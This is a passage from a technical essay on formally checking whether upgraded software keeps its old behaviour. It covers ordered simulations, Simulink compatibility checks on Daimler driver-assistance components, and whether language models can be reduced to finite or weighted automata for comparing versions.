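The team tested the check on EqBench-C, a collection of 272 pairs of small C programs. Without contracts, the check reached a verdict on 70 pairs and ran out of time or hit an error on the rest. By the benchmark's labels, 56 verdicts were correct and 14 were false alarms, but some of those alarms were justified because the benchmark had wrongly labelled nine pairs as equivalent. With contracts from Anthropic's Opus 4.8, the check reached 105 verdicts, adding 9 correct ones and 26 false alarms. The 9 new correct verdicts all identified real differences, so the contracts did not help prove any more pairs equivalent.

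The tool's approvals were more reliable than its alarms. Across three language models, it approved only one pair that the benchmark labels as different, and those two programs give the same results wherever the old one terminates. An engineer can trust a pass, but most updates to programs like these would not pass.

### "At least as good as"

Conditional equivalence works for a school arithmetic problem, which has one right answer. If a user asks for an explanation of photosynthesis, there are many good answers, but conditional equivalence would require the new version to repeat the old explanation word for word. The user wants an explanation at least as good as the old one.

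*Preorder-Constrained Simulations for Program Refinement with Effects*, by Muroya, Sanada and Urabe, defines a simulation in which labels need not match exactly but are compared by an ordering Q that the engineer chooses. Here v Q w means that the label sequence w ranks at least as high as v. In the simplest case, if the relation pairs state s of the old version with state t of the new one, then for every old step s —a→ s′ the new version must have a sequence of steps from t to some t′, with labels w, such that a Q w and the relation also pairs s′ with t′. If the old version can finish at some point, the new one must be able to finish too, with a sequence that ranks at least as high. A look-ahead bound lets the comparison cover several steps at once, which helps when two programs do the same things in a different order.

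If Q is equality, this is ordinary simulation. Muroya and colleagues mainly want to compare the efficiency of programs, so they also use orderings that count steps. For example, one program computes 2 × 3 + 2 × 4 in three steps, and another computes 2 × (3 + 4) in two. If the ordering ranks fewer steps higher, the second program can simulate the first even though their steps do not correspond one to one. In general, if the new version simulates the old one under an ordering, every complete trace of the old version has a counterpart in the new version that ranks at least as high.

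Q must be reflexive, transitive and preserved under concatenation, meaning that if v₁ Q w₁ and v₂ Q w₂, then v₁v₂ Q w₁w₂. The last condition is necessary because the proof assembles a whole trace from separately matched pieces. "At least as good as" is reflexive, but it can fail the other two conditions.

Transitivity can fail when quality has several aspects. Suppose a reviewer ranks three explanations A, B and C as follows and prefers whichever wins on at least two of the three criteria:

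| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A | B | C |
| Clarity | B | C | A |
| Brevity | C | A | B |

A beats B, C beats A, and B beats C. A developer could update from B to A, to C, and back to B, and the reviewer would approve each step as an improvement. After the second update, users would have C, which the reviewer considers worse than B, the explanation they started with.

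Concatenation can fail because parts of an answer depend on each other. Suppose the old version of a travel assistant says, "Take the bus. It leaves from the north side of the square." The new version recommends the train, which is faster, but keeps the second sentence. Each sentence is at least as good as the one it replaces, but the traveller now waits for the train in the wrong place.

A numerical score solves the first problem, because the ordering of numbers is transitive. Comparing total scores also satisfies the concatenation condition and is one of the orderings that Muroya and colleagues list. But in a total, one excellent answer can make up for a terrible one, just as a rising average can hide negative flips.

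Another ordering on their list is more promising. Each label is a set of properties, and one sequence ranks at least as high as another if they have the same length and each of its sets contains the corresponding set in the other. For open-ended answers, the label could be the set of requirements that an answer meets, such as "gives the correct dose" or "mentions the side effects". The new answer is then at least as good as the old one if it meets every requirement that the old one met. This ordering is transitive, and concatenation preserves it. Nobody has to weigh accuracy against brevity, because a preorder may leave two answers unranked, in which case the update gets no certificate.

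The hard part is then writing the list and judging which requirements an answer meets. Requirements that apply to several answers together, such as consistency with earlier advice, are also difficult to express because each answer has its own label. To catch the travel assistant's mistake, a reviewer would have to judge the second sentence in light of the first.

The direction of the simulation still matters when answers are ordered. If the new version is nondeterministic, the relation guarantees that it *can* give an answer at least as good as each old one, not that it will. An engineer can instead swap the two versions and reverse the ordering, which guarantees that every new answer is at least as good as *some* answer the old version could have given. That might be the old version's worst answer, as with the Attendant-only barrier. Under greedy decoding, each version gives only one answer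 to each question, so this problem does not arise.

### The same upgrade for two users

Even with an agreed ordering, an update can harm one user but not another. *Synchronous and Bidirectional Component Interfaces* (2002) describes refinement as the question of whether one component can replace another in *every* design. McCamant and Ernst (2003), in *Predicting Problems Caused by Component Upgrades*, consider only a particular user's system.

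One example is a routine that swaps the elements at positions i and j of a list. Version 1 stores one element in a temporary variable. Version 2 avoids this by combining the two elements three times with exclusive or (XOR). The XOR of a number with itself is zero, so if i and j are the same position, the first XOR overwrites the element with zero.

The upgrade is safe for a user who sorts lists with bubble sort, which exchanges only neighbouring elements. Another user sorts with selection sort, which repeatedly moves the smallest remaining element to the front and sometimes exchanges an element with itself. Version 1 handled that case correctly, but version 2 destroys the data. A check that covers every possible environment would have to reject the upgrade for both users, unless the routine's specification had already excluded calls with two equal positions.

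McCamant and Ernst's tool observes how the user's program calls the old version and summarises the calls as conditions that held before them (A_pre) and after them (A_post). The supplier does the same for the new version while running its own tests, which gives T_pre and T_post. The tool approves the upgrade if

A_pre ⇒ T_pre and (A_pre ∧ T_post) ⇒ A_post.

The first part means that the supplier has tested the new version under all the conditions in which the user calls it. The second means that its tested behaviour provides everything the user's program has come to rely on. Bubble sort always calls the routine with j = i + 1, so the supplier's condition i ≠ j holds. Selection sort guarantees only i ≤ j, so the tool issues a warning.

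In a trial with a Perl arithmetic module and a currency program that uses it, the tool approved an upgrade that largely rewrote the multiplication routine. It checked 1,130 properties in about five seconds, although the researchers first had to adjust their test script and supply some hints. The tool warned against another upgrade, which fixed a serious bug that made the old version treat $1.67 and $1.75 as equal. McCamant and Ernst accept such warnings because no tool can determine whether a change is desirable without a specification.

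This approval is weaker than a simulation certificate because the conditions generalise from observed calls. It also holds only while the user's program keeps calling the routine in the same way. If the bubble sort program later gains a function that may swap an element with itself, the previously safe upgrade will start overwriting data with zeros.

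## A finite-state check on car software

Carmakers maintain several versions of a component at once, because older cars keep running older software and cars of the same model differ in their optional features. An engineer may want to install a new version in an old car, or go back to an old version when the new one proves faulty. Experts used to work out by hand which versions could replace which and record the results in tables. Rumpe, Schulze and colleagues (2015), in *Behavioral Compatibility of Simulink Models for Product Line Maintenance and Evolution*, automated this with a simulation check and tried it on driver-assistance software from Daimler.

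The components were models built in Simulink, a program in which engineers draw a controller as a diagram of blocks, such as adders, switches and delays, connected by lines that carry signals. These models run in fixed time steps. A delay block keeps a value from one step to the next, so the delays hold most of the model's state.

Rumpe and colleagues define *backward compatibility* as old ⪯ new, *upward compatibility* as new ⪯ old and *full compatibility* as both. Because the models are deterministic, the two directions can differ only when the versions accept different inputs, for example when the newer one has an extra input or accepts a wider range of values. A backward-compatible version must reproduce the old one's outputs on every input the old one accepted, but may behave in any way on other inputs.

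### From a block diagram to a list of states

The tool first pairs the inputs and outputs of the two versions, mostly by name. It then turns each diagram into a control-flow graph. The graph shows the order the blocks compute their values in, and it branches wherever a switch selects between two signals.

One of the paper's examples is a flip-flop, a component that remembers a single bit. Its diagram contains two constants, a delay and two switches. The tool follows the graph and substitutes each block's formula into the next, until only three rules remain:

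| Inputs | Output and new stored value |
|---|---|
| reset is on | false |
| reset is off, set is on | true |
| both are off | the old stored value |

These rules form an automaton with one state, one Boolean variable and three conditional steps. The simulation check compares states, but this automaton's memory is in its variable. The tool therefore *unfolds* the variable by creating a separate state for each value. This turns the flip-flop into an ordinary transition system with two states.

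The tool needs a state for every combination of variable values. Three Boolean variables give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 states, and three 8-bit integers give about 16.8 million. This exponential growth with the number of variables is called state explosion.

Often a component can never reach most of these combinations. Rumpe and colleagues give the example of an automaton with an integer variable d between 2 and 100 and an integer input u between 0 and 249. If u < d and d ≤ 5, the new value of d is 2d + u. Otherwise d stays the same. The variable starts at 2:

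| Value of d | Inputs that change it | Possible new values |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0, 1 | 4, 5 |
| 4 | 0 to 3 | 8, 9, 10, 11 |
| 5 | 0 to 4 | 10, 11, 12, 13, 14 |
| 8 to 14 | none | – |

Unfolding the whole range would create 99 states, but only ten are reachable: 2, 4, 5 and 8 to 14. To find them, the tool first calculates which new values each old value can lead to. It uses the conditions to narrow the ranges, then tries every remaining combination on a graphics chip. This leaves fewer states later, but the calculation becomes slow when a variable has a very large range.

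### Comparing the versions with a solver

The tool then compares pairs of states, beginning with the two start states. For each pair, it uses Z3, a Microsoft program that determines whether a logical formula can be true, to check whether any input makes the outputs differ. If none does, the tool matches the steps of the old version with those of the new one and repeats the check on the states they lead to. It skips pairs it has already visited, so it finishes even when the automata contain loops.

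Matching one old step may take several new ones. Suppose the old version has one step for all speeds below 50 km/h, and the new version has one for speeds below 30 and another for speeds from 30 to 49. Z3 can establish from the conditions alone, without trying each speed, that the two new steps together cover the old one. The tool also has to check the states that each new step leads to. Inputs therefore add much less work than stored variables, because the tool can leave an input as a symbol in a formula but has to turn every value of a stored variable into a state.

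If the check fails, the tool constructs an input sequence that makes the outputs differ. An engineer can replay it in Simulink to find the cause and judge whether the difference is a fault or a repair.

Successive versions usually share much of their code, which the tool uses to make the comparison smaller. When it finds the same calculation in both control-flow graphs, it removes the calculation and supplies its result to both versions as a new input. If the versions agree for every value of that input, they also agree for the values the calculation really produces, so a pass remains valid. A failure, however, may come from a value the calculation never produces. For example, if the shared calculation never gives a speed above 130 km/h and the versions differ only above 130, the tool would report a difference that can never occur in the car, because the new input is unrestricted.

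The tool also builds a separate automaton for each output, because one output may depend on only a few of the stored variables. In the best case this reduces the number of states exponentially. In the worst case every output depends on all the stored variables, and a component with k outputs takes k times as long.

### When the new version has an extra input

Version 4 of Daimler's cruise control has an input that version 3 lacks, which indicates whether a function called "follow to stop" is active. Comparing the versions requires a value for this input. Rumpe and colleagues first tried to calculate it from the other inputs, but Z3 often could not solve the resulting equations, so they used a constant instead.

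To find a suitable constant, the tool uses the fact that every reachable state of the old version must have a partner in the new version with the same output. After simplification, version 3 has two states, a₃ and b₃, and version 4 has two states, a₄ and b₄. Let C be the output that indicates whether the cruise control is active, F the new input, P the parking brake, L the speed limiter and V the speed. The tool asks Z3 for a value of F such that, for all values of P, L and V,

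[C(a₃) = C(a₄) or C(a₃) = C(b₄)] and [C(b₃) = C(a₄) or C(b₃) = C(b₄)].

Z3 returned F = false. Equal outputs are necessary for simulation but not sufficient, because states with equal outputs may still lead to states with different ones. The tool therefore has to run the full check with F = false, and if that fails, it looks for another constant.

The check passed, so version 4 can replace version 3 in any car that keeps the new input set to false. The certificate does not cover cars that use the new function, which may be the reason for the upgrade. That function needs separate testing, and version 3 has no equivalent behaviour to compare it with.

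### Results on the Daimler components

Daimler provided four versions of a driver-assistance system that it had simplified for a research project. Rumpe and colleagues chose two parts that used only blocks their prototype could handle. The first, which determines whether cruise control is active, grew from 26 blocks in version 1 to 33 in version 4. The second, a speed limiter, had 66 blocks and came in two variants, with and without traffic-sign detection.

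| Replacement | Compatible? | In reverse? | Time for both directions | With shared parts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control 3 → 4 | yes, with "follow to stop" fixed to false | no | 30.1 s | 2.9 s |
| Cruise control 1 → 3 | no | no | 14.5 s | 8.3 s |
| Limiter without → with sign detection | yes, with sign detection fixed to false | no | 41.0 s | 0.6 s |

The times are for the simulation check alone. For versions 3 and 4 with shared parts removed, building and unfolding the automata took another 2.4 seconds.

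The cruise control shows state explosion on a small scale. Version 4 has three Boolean variables, which produce 8 states with 74 steps between them. Removing the parts it shares with version 3 leaves one variable, 2 states and 6 steps. Versions 1 and 3 have less in common, so removing their shared parts leaves two variables and 4 states.

Three of the limiter's four outputs came from identical calculations in both variants, so they needed no simulation check. Only the output for the maximum speed depended on sign detection.

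A single input sequence is enough to make the check fail, so the verdict on versions 1 and 3 does not show how often they differ.

### Where unfolding failed

Unfolding requires every stored variable to have a finite range. Every number in a computer has one, so simulation between two such Simulink models is always decidable, as Rumpe and colleagues point out. But a 64-bit floating-point number, Simulink's default type, has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ bit patterns, and a table with one row for each would be too large for any computer.

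The speed limiter stores a floating-point value. When Rumpe and colleagues treated this value as part of the limiter's state, calculating its possible changes for one output took 777 seconds. The component had only 66 blocks, but the range of this one variable kept the tool from completing the unfolding in a reasonable time.

The limiter results in the table depend on treating the stored value as a global variable that other parts of the car overwrite before the limiter reads it. The value then counted as an input, and the same calculation took a third of a second. This is reasonable if other parts do overwrite the value, but it would not help with a component that has to remember a real number itself, such as a controller that adds up past errors.

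Fixed-point numbers, which have a set number of digits after the decimal point, could be stored as pairs of integers, but Rumpe and colleagues expected this to increase the number of states dramatically. They concluded that their method can compare similar components of about a hundred blocks in a few minutes.

### Relating variables without unfolding them

In a follow-up paper, *Fast Simulation Preorder Algorithm*, Kusmenko, Shumeiko and colleagues (2018) admit that the original tool was sometimes slower than checking by hand. Their main improvement is to look for a relation between the two versions' stored variables before unfolding either version.

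In their example, both components receive three inputs, a, d and e, and use the values from the previous time step. The first stores a, d and e and outputs a² + d + e + 1. The second stores a², d + 1 and e and outputs their sum. The outputs are always equal, although the components store different numbers.

The tool uses Z3 to check whether each variable of the second component is a linear function of those of the first. Z3 finds that the second component's stored d is always the first one's plus 1, and that the stored values of e are equal, so the tool can replace these variables with formulas. It still has to unfold a, because a² is not a linear function of a. If each input has three possible values, unfolding all three variables gives 27 states and 729 steps for each component, and comparing the steps takes 19,683 calls to Z3. Unfolding only a reduces this to 27 calls.

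A formula such as "the second value is the first plus 1" describes part of a simulation relation without listing pairs of states. People had already written such relations by hand for systems with infinitely many states, but here a program finds them. On the Daimler software, checking that version 4 can replace version 3 took 0.25 seconds, compared with 4.8 seconds for the older method in the same study.

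This relaxes the limit on memory only where the versions' variables are linearly related, and any other variables still have to be unfolded. It is also unclear from the study whether the method could have handled the limiter's floating-point value, because Kusmenko and colleagues again simplified it, this time to a plain output without a history.

Their other ideas had mixed results. Rewriting conditions in a standard form let the tool recognise equal ones without calling Z3. This cut the time by up to 47 per cent in some comparisons but nearly doubled it in another. An index for finding matching steps took 79 seconds to build for a state with 50 steps, while the simple search it was meant to replace took 0.14 seconds.

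### Other checks on industrial software

Bandyopadhyay and Sarkar (2025), in *Verifying Correctness of PLC Software during System Evolution using Model Containment Approach*, studied a similar problem in factory controllers. They checked whether upgrades of 80 programs from an open-source library kept their old behaviour. Checks took 1.4 to 6.1 seconds on average, depending on the programs' complexity. Their tool compares formulas along paths through the two programs and ignores variables that occur in only one of them. In one example, an upgrade adds a safety sensor that stops a robot arm when a guard is missing. The tool certifies that the old behaviour survives, which is true only while the guard is in place.

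This tool also handles only integer and Boolean variables. It can reject a harmless rewrite, such as one that splits a loop in half or replaces a multiplication with additions and shifts. An engineer then has to examine the upgrade by hand.

*Dynamic Component Substitutability Analysis*, by Sharygina, Chaki and colleagues, had already proposed two separate checks for upgraded components in 2005. One checks that the new version keeps all old behaviour except known bugs, and the other checks that the whole system still meets its old safety requirements.

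Another approach keeps the stored numbers in formulas from the start. *SMT-Based Model Checking of Industrial Simulink Models* (Ishii, Tomita and colleagues, 2022) uses Z3 to check whether a single Simulink model always satisfies a given property. The proofs show that if the property holds for several consecutive steps, it also holds at the next one. Ishii and colleagues applied the method to models of up to 712 blocks, although for each property they first removed the blocks that did not affect it. They did not use it to compare two versions, but an engineer could do so by putting both into one model, giving them the same inputs and checking that their outputs are always equal.

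Floating-point numbers still took a lot of computation, even without unfolding. Z3 can treat them approximately, as ideal numbers that never need rounding, or exactly, bit by bit. The exact method scaled about ten times worse and settled only 15 of 28 test cases when given an hour for each. The approximate method was faster, but a proof about ideal numbers may not hold for a program that rounds.

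All these certificates also depend on an accurate translation of the diagram into formulas. In 8-bit arithmetic, for example, a Simulink block that multiplies 127 by 2 returns −2 or 127, depending on its overflow setting. Ishii, Tomita and colleagues (2026), in *Bit-Precise Conformance Testing of Simulink Model Checkers*, tested verification tools on ten types of block, one at a time, against Simulink's simulator. Simulink's official verification tool passed an average of 96 per cent of the tests, and some of its failures were due to errors and timeouts. The Z3-based tool passed all of them, but only after the team had used the tests to find and fix many bugs in its translation.

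## Whether a neural network can be described by a finite automaton

Whether a neural network has an infinite state space depends on the kind of network and on what counts as its state. People often cite infinite state spaces to explain why simulation checks fail on neural networks. These networks contain thousands of floating-point variables, and a single such variable was enough to stop the Daimler tool from unfolding a speed limiter.

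### What each kind of network remembers

A feedforward network, such as an image classifier, has only one state, so one such network simulates another only if both compute the same function. The set of inputs is finite but very large. For example, there are about 10^1,888 possible greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 shades.

A recurrent network carries its hidden state forward from one input to the next. Marzouk (2020), in *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines*, defines a sequential machine as one that can have any set of states, so the definition covers both finite automata and recurrent networks. If the hidden values are real numbers, there are infinitely many states, and some questions about such networks have no general algorithm. *Sequential Neural Networks as Automata* (2019) finds that the LSTM, a type of recurrent network, is strictly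 more powerful than a finite-state machine because it can add to its memory cells and so use a cell as a counter with no upper limit.

Real computers, however, round numbers. In 16-bit floating-point arithmetic, 2,048 + 1 rounds to 2,048, so a counter that goes up by one gets stuck there. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, note that a recurrent network with D hidden values of k bits each is a finite automaton with 2^(kD) states. For 4,096 values of 16 bits, that is 2^65,536 states, a number with 19,729 digits.

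Rounding also makes the result depend on the order of additions. In the same arithmetic, (2,048 + 1) + 1 is 2,048, but 2,048 + (1 + 1) is 2,050. Bergsträßer and colleagues therefore assume a fixed order. If two computers add in different orders, a network may fail an exact comparison with itself.

A language model with a limited context window has finitely many states, even if its internal values are real numbers, because the text in the window determines everything it computes. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) proves that such a model is exactly a finite Markov chain, a transition system in which the probability of each step depends only on the current state. The states are all the texts that fit in the window, so a vocabulary of T tokens and a window of K tokens give T + T² + … + T^K states. Each step appends a token and, once the window is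 full, drops the oldest one.

Zekri and colleagues wrote out the whole Markov chain for a toy model with two tokens, 0 and 1, and a window of three. It has 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 states with two possible successors each, so 28 probabilities describe it completely, and an engineer could compare two versions one probability at a time. With a window of 100 tokens, the same model would have about 2.5 × 10³⁰ states. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a window of 1,000 would have about 10^5,000. For GPT-3, Zekri and colleagues estimate about 10^9,632 possible steps between states, compared with 5 × 10¹¹ tokens in its training text.

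The chain is finite only because the context window is finite. Without that limit, a transformer has to store something for every token it has read. *Transformers are Stateless Differentiable Neural Computers* (2026) describes the memory of one attention layer as a list that gains an entry with each token.

An agent is a language model that acts through tools, for example by editing files or running programs. Its behaviour depends on those files as well as on the text in its context window, and one megabyte of files has about 10^2,408,240 possible contents. If other people also edit a file, an engineer can treat it as new input each time the agent reads it, as Rumpe and colleagues did with the speed limiter's stored value when other parts of the car overwrote it. But notes that the agent writes for itself and reads back later are part of its memory.

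| System | What it keeps between steps | Number of states |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | nothing | 1, with about 10^1,888 inputs |
| Recurrent network, 4,096 real numbers | hidden state | infinite |
| The same network in 16-bit numbers | hidden state | about 10^19,728 |
| Language model, 100,000 tokens, window of 1,000 | text in the window | about 10^5,000 |
| The same model as an agent with 1 MB of files | text and files | about 10^2,413,240 |

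### Why finiteness does not help

Only one row of the table is infinite, so the usual explanation is mostly wrong. For every other row, the elimination procedure for finite systems would in principle find the largest simulation. But the procedure starts by listing every pair of states, and there are too many pairs to store, even with all of the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

The Daimler tool kept its lists short by leaving out states that the component could never reach. This does not help with a language model, because a user can type any text that fits in the context window, so every such text is a reachable state.

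An argument about the update itself can sometimes remove the need to list the network's states. In *Memory as a Markov Matrix*, Pethkar, Xiong and colleagues (2026) study updates that add new words to a language model. They define the absence of forgetting as leaving all the old transition probabilities unchanged, in which case the two versions simulate each other exactly on any text without new words. Their method changes only the numbers that represent the new tokens, so the rest of the network computes what it did before if the old tokens never lead to new ones.

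Their proofs make that assumption and also simplify the model so that the next token depends only on the last one. In the experiments, old tokens could lead to new ones, and the method caused little or no forgetting. Ordinary retraining changes weights throughout the network, so this argument doesn't apply to it.

### Counting behaviours instead of states

Many of the states counted in the table behave alike. An automaton can use the same state for two texts if adding the same continuation to both always gives the same output. By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, which Marzouk uses as a starting point, the smallest automaton for a yes-or-no task has exactly one state for each group of texts that are equivalent in this way. A network with 10^19,728 possible hidden states might have only a few such groups, in which case a small automaton could reproduce its outputs.

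Some neural networks can be described by a finite automaton. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) examines a recurrent network that reads ones and zeros and outputs whether the number of ones so far is odd. The extraction procedure first treats the hidden state after each input sequence as a separate state of the automaton. It then follows each state's transitions on 0 and 1 and merges indistinguishable states. For the trained network, this leaves a finite number of states. The task itself needs only two, "odd" and "even".

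For other networks, no small automaton exists. Bergsträßer and colleagues construct transformers that accept a text only if it lists all binary numbers of a given length in order. With four digits, the text must list 0000, 0001, 0010 and so on up to 1111, with a letter and a separator after each number. The transformer can check this with little computation because it only has to compare each number with the one before. The shortest text it accepts has 16 × 6 = 96 symbols.

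A finite automaton for the same task needs at least 97 states. With fewer, it would visit some state twice while reading the 96 symbols of the shortest accepted text, and cutting out the loop would give a shorter text that it also accepts. The team stacks such counters in rows to obtain transformers whose shortest accepted text has at least 2^(2^n) symbols, although the transformer's size grows only as a power of n. For n = 10, an equivalent automaton needs more than 10³⁰⁸ states.

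These transformers use an idealised form of attention that selects exactly one position in the text, and the team designed them to be hard to describe. The result shows that not every transformer can be described by a small automaton, but a trained network may still be.

### Extracting an automaton from a trained network

*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) introduced an influential extraction method that uses L*, an algorithm Dana Angluin published in 1987. L* can learn an automaton exactly if it can get answers to two kinds of question. The first is whether the target accepts a given word, which a program can answer by running the network. The second is whether a proposed automaton is correct on every word and, if not, which word it gets wrong. Running the network cannot answer this, because there are infinitely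 many words to check.

Weiss and colleagues approximate the second answer as follows:

1. The program divides the space of hidden states into regions, initially just one, and treats each region as a state. This gives a second, rough automaton.
2. It explores both automata in parallel until they conflict, and runs the network on the words involved.
3. If the network contradicts the L* automaton, L* uses that word to improve it. Otherwise the program splits a region of the rough automaton.
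4. It stops when the two automata agree.

Each correction is based on a real run of the network, but even when the two automata finally agree, the network may differ from them, because both may be wrong about the same word.

The method worked well on small artificial languages. It recovered the right automaton for each of seven standard test languages, which need at most five states, in under two seconds. In 36 of 54 further trials on random languages, it recovered exactly the language the network had been trained on. An older method that divides each hidden value's range into equal intervals did much worse. Even two intervals per value gave 2⁵⁰ regions for the smallest networks, and after 1,000 seconds the method had often produced more than 60,000 states without completing an automaton. However, such grids do give guarantees for some stable physical systems.

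Extracting an automaton from a network that recognised simple email addresses was harder. The network had scored 100 per cent on 40,000 training examples and 2,000 test examples, but within seconds the program found that the network accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. After 178 seconds, L* proposed an automaton with 134 states whose accuracy on the training set was nearly random, and the next round ran out of time. The extraction failed to produce a usable automaton but found faults that the test set had missed.

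Wei, Zhang and Sun (2022) found in *Extracting Weighted Finite Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks for Natural Languages* that exact learning does not scale to the large vocabulary of natural language, and that methods which do scale are imprecise. One reason for the imprecision is that most combinations of a state and a word never occur in the sample. An automaton with 100 states and 10,000 words needs a million entries in its transition table, and a sample of 50,000 words can fill at most a twentieth of them. *Weighted Automata Extraction and Explanation of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses an empirical rule to fill in the missing entries. This improves precision, but the filled-in entries describe steps that nobody has observed the network take.

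*Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extracts automata from recurrent networks that act as agents in partly observable environments. Because automata learning works poorly when there are many possible actions and observations, the paper also trains a second network, with a fixed number of memory states, to imitate the first. Imitation often gave better results, but unlike automata learning, it has no convergence guarantee.

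For transformers, *Automata Extraction from Transformers* (2024) builds an intermediate model with a continuous state and then applies L* to it. *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (2024) queries the transformer directly, arguing that an automaton extracted through an intermediate recurrent network describes that network and not the transformer.

### From transformers to weighted automata

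*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, October 2026) proposed a reduction with explicit error bounds. A weighted automaton replaces the current state with a list of r numbers. Each token has its own r × r table of weights, and reading the token multiplies the list by that table. A final weighted sum turns the list into an output. The list has finite length but can take infinitely many values, so the elimination procedure does not apply to weighted automata either. Other algorithms can still decide whether two weighted automata compute the same function.

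Suppose a function f counts the letter *a* in a text. Its Hankel matrix has a row for every possible beginning of a text and a column for every possible ending, and each cell contains the value of f for the two joined together:

| Beginning | Ending: empty | Ending: *a* | Ending: *aa* |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| *a* | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| *aa* | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The third row is twice the second minus the first. All the other rows can be calculated from two rows, however far the matrix extends, so its rank is 2. By a classical theorem, the rank equals the length of the shortest list that a weighted automaton for f can use. Here the list contains the number 1 and the count so far, and reading an *a* adds the first number to the second.

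Agarwal and colleagues rewrite a transformer as a recurrent network. They fill in the Hankel matrix for beginnings and endings of at most θ tokens, find the closest matrix of rank r, and calculate the automaton's weights from that matrix. If the original matrix already has rank r, the automaton is exact for texts up to length θ. Otherwise, the error on each of these texts is at most a constant times the error in the rank-r matrix.

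The total error is the sum, over all texts, of the differences between the probabilities that the automaton and the network assign. Let γ be this sum for texts of at most θ tokens, and δ the probability of a longer text. The automaton's distance from the network's distribution is at most γ + 2δ. If the network itself approximates some other distribution, the network's error must be added to this bound to get a bound on the automaton's distance from that distribution.

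The computation required grows exponentially with θ. With 100,000 tokens and θ = 2, there are about 10¹⁰ beginnings and as many endings, so the matrix has 10²⁰ cells. At a million runs of the network per second, filling it would take three million years. Small errors also add up over so many texts. To keep γ below 0.01 over 10¹⁰ texts, the average error per text must be below 10⁻¹². Agarwal and colleagues say that these difficulties kept them from trying the method on a real transformer.

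### A recurrence for one fixed query

The first step of the reduction also has a gap. An attention layer computes a query, a key and a value for each token. Its output at any position is an average of the values so far, each weighted by e^(q·k), where q is the current token's query and k is the key that goes with the value. The recurrent network of Agarwal and colleagues reads the text once and keeps two running totals, one of the weights and one of the weighted values. But it uses the last token's query from the start, before it has read that token.

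If the text continues, the query changes and the old totals are no longer enough. Take two texts of two tokens each, whose keys and values are single numbers:

| Text | Keys | Values | Average with query 0 | Average with query ln 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0, 1 | 10, 20 | 15 | 17.5 |
| Second | 0, 1 | 20, 10 | 15 | 12.5 |

With query 0, every token has weight 1, so both texts give a total weight of 2 and a weighted sum of 30. If the next token's query is ln 3, the correct averages for the two texts differ, but they can't be computed from identical totals. The construction therefore computes one output correctly (apart from an error in the final formula, which divides by the total weight twice), but its totals can't serve as a state from which the network can continue.

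The proof also covers only one layer. For a single layer, the gap can be repaired because the query depends only on the current token, so the recurrent network could keep separate totals for each token in the vocabulary. In deeper layers, the query depends on the whole text so far. *Transformers are RNNs* (2020) gives a proper recurrence whose totals do not depend on the query, but for exact softmax attention these totals would need infinitely many numbers.

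The rest of the reduction does not need the recurrent network. A program can fill in the Hankel matrix by running the transformer itself, with any number of layers, on each text. The important question is then whether the matrix has low rank.

### Evidence from real language models

Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, measured a closely related matrix for several open models. Its cells contain logarithms of next-token probabilities, so the corresponding stand-in for the model is a kind of weighted automaton with a softmax at the end. They could not compute the full matrix, so they sampled up to 10,000 beginnings and up to 10,000 continuations.

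They measured how quickly the singular values of the matrix shrink. These values give the size of its successive components. If the i-th value falls faster than 1/√i, some fixed rank is enough for a given average error, however large the matrix becomes, but if it falls more slowly, the necessary rank grows with the matrix. For OLMo-7b, the values fell as a power of i with an exponent of about 0.536, slightly above the threshold of one half. The exponent for an untrained copy of the smaller OLMo-1b was about 0.374, so the structure emerges during training.

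Agarwal and colleagues argue that no approach of their kind can avoid exponential complexity. But *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) had already given an algorithm that learns a stand-in in polynomial time if the rank is low enough. The algorithm chooses which texts to query instead of filling in the whole matrix.

The guarantee requires the error to fall quickly as the rank increases, but in a related model, OLMo2-1b, the error fell only as about rank^(−0.1). At that rate, halving the error requires multiplying the rank by 1,024. A simplified version of the algorithm, applied to a tiny model of children's stories, produced a stand-in of rank 4,000, which generated a story about a baby bear who "was very upset, but he still soundly looked down the newspaper".

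The measured error is also an average, weighted towards texts that the model is likely to produce. An automaton can have a low average error and still be wrong about how the model responds to an unusual request, so a regression there might go unnoticed.

### A test with no room for doubt

The second half of the paper by Agarwal and colleagues describes an identity test for checking whether a model's outputs follow a known distribution. To compare two versions of a model, an engineer could turn the old version into a weighted automaton and test samples from the new version against it. With high probability, the test should accept if the distance between the distributions is below ε and reject if it is above ε.

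No test with a fixed number of samples can reliably decide whether a distribution is within ε of a known one. Suppose the known distribution is a fair coin and ε is 0.1. A coin that lands heads with probability p is at distance 2|p − 0.5| from it, so the test must accept a coin with p = 0.5499 and reject one with p = 0.5501. Telling these two apart reliably takes tens of millions of tosses, and coins even closer to 0.55 take more. The sample size in the theorem depends on ε but not on how close the true distance is to ε.

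The test relies on a standard procedure that accepts below ε/3, rejects above ε, and may give either answer in between. In an attempt to close this gap, the proof subtracts an upper bound on the probability of long texts as if it were the exact value. A corrected theorem would need two thresholds.

The formula for the truncation length θ is also wrong. Consider a program that prints the letter *a* repeatedly, stopping before each letter with probability 0.1. To leave at most 1 per cent of the probability to longer texts, θ must be at least 43. The formula gives 2, which leaves 73 per cent.

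These errors can be repaired, but the required sample size is a bigger obstacle. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and texts of at most three tokens, the formula already requires more than 10¹³ samples. Passing the test would also be weak evidence that the new version has no regressions. If ε is 0.01, a version that gives disastrous answers 0.4 per cent of the time can pass, because moving that much probability changes the total distance by only 0.008.

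### What two stand-ins prove about two networks

Suppose an engineer has a good stand-in for each version and an exact check shows that the stand-ins are equivalent. By the triangle inequality,

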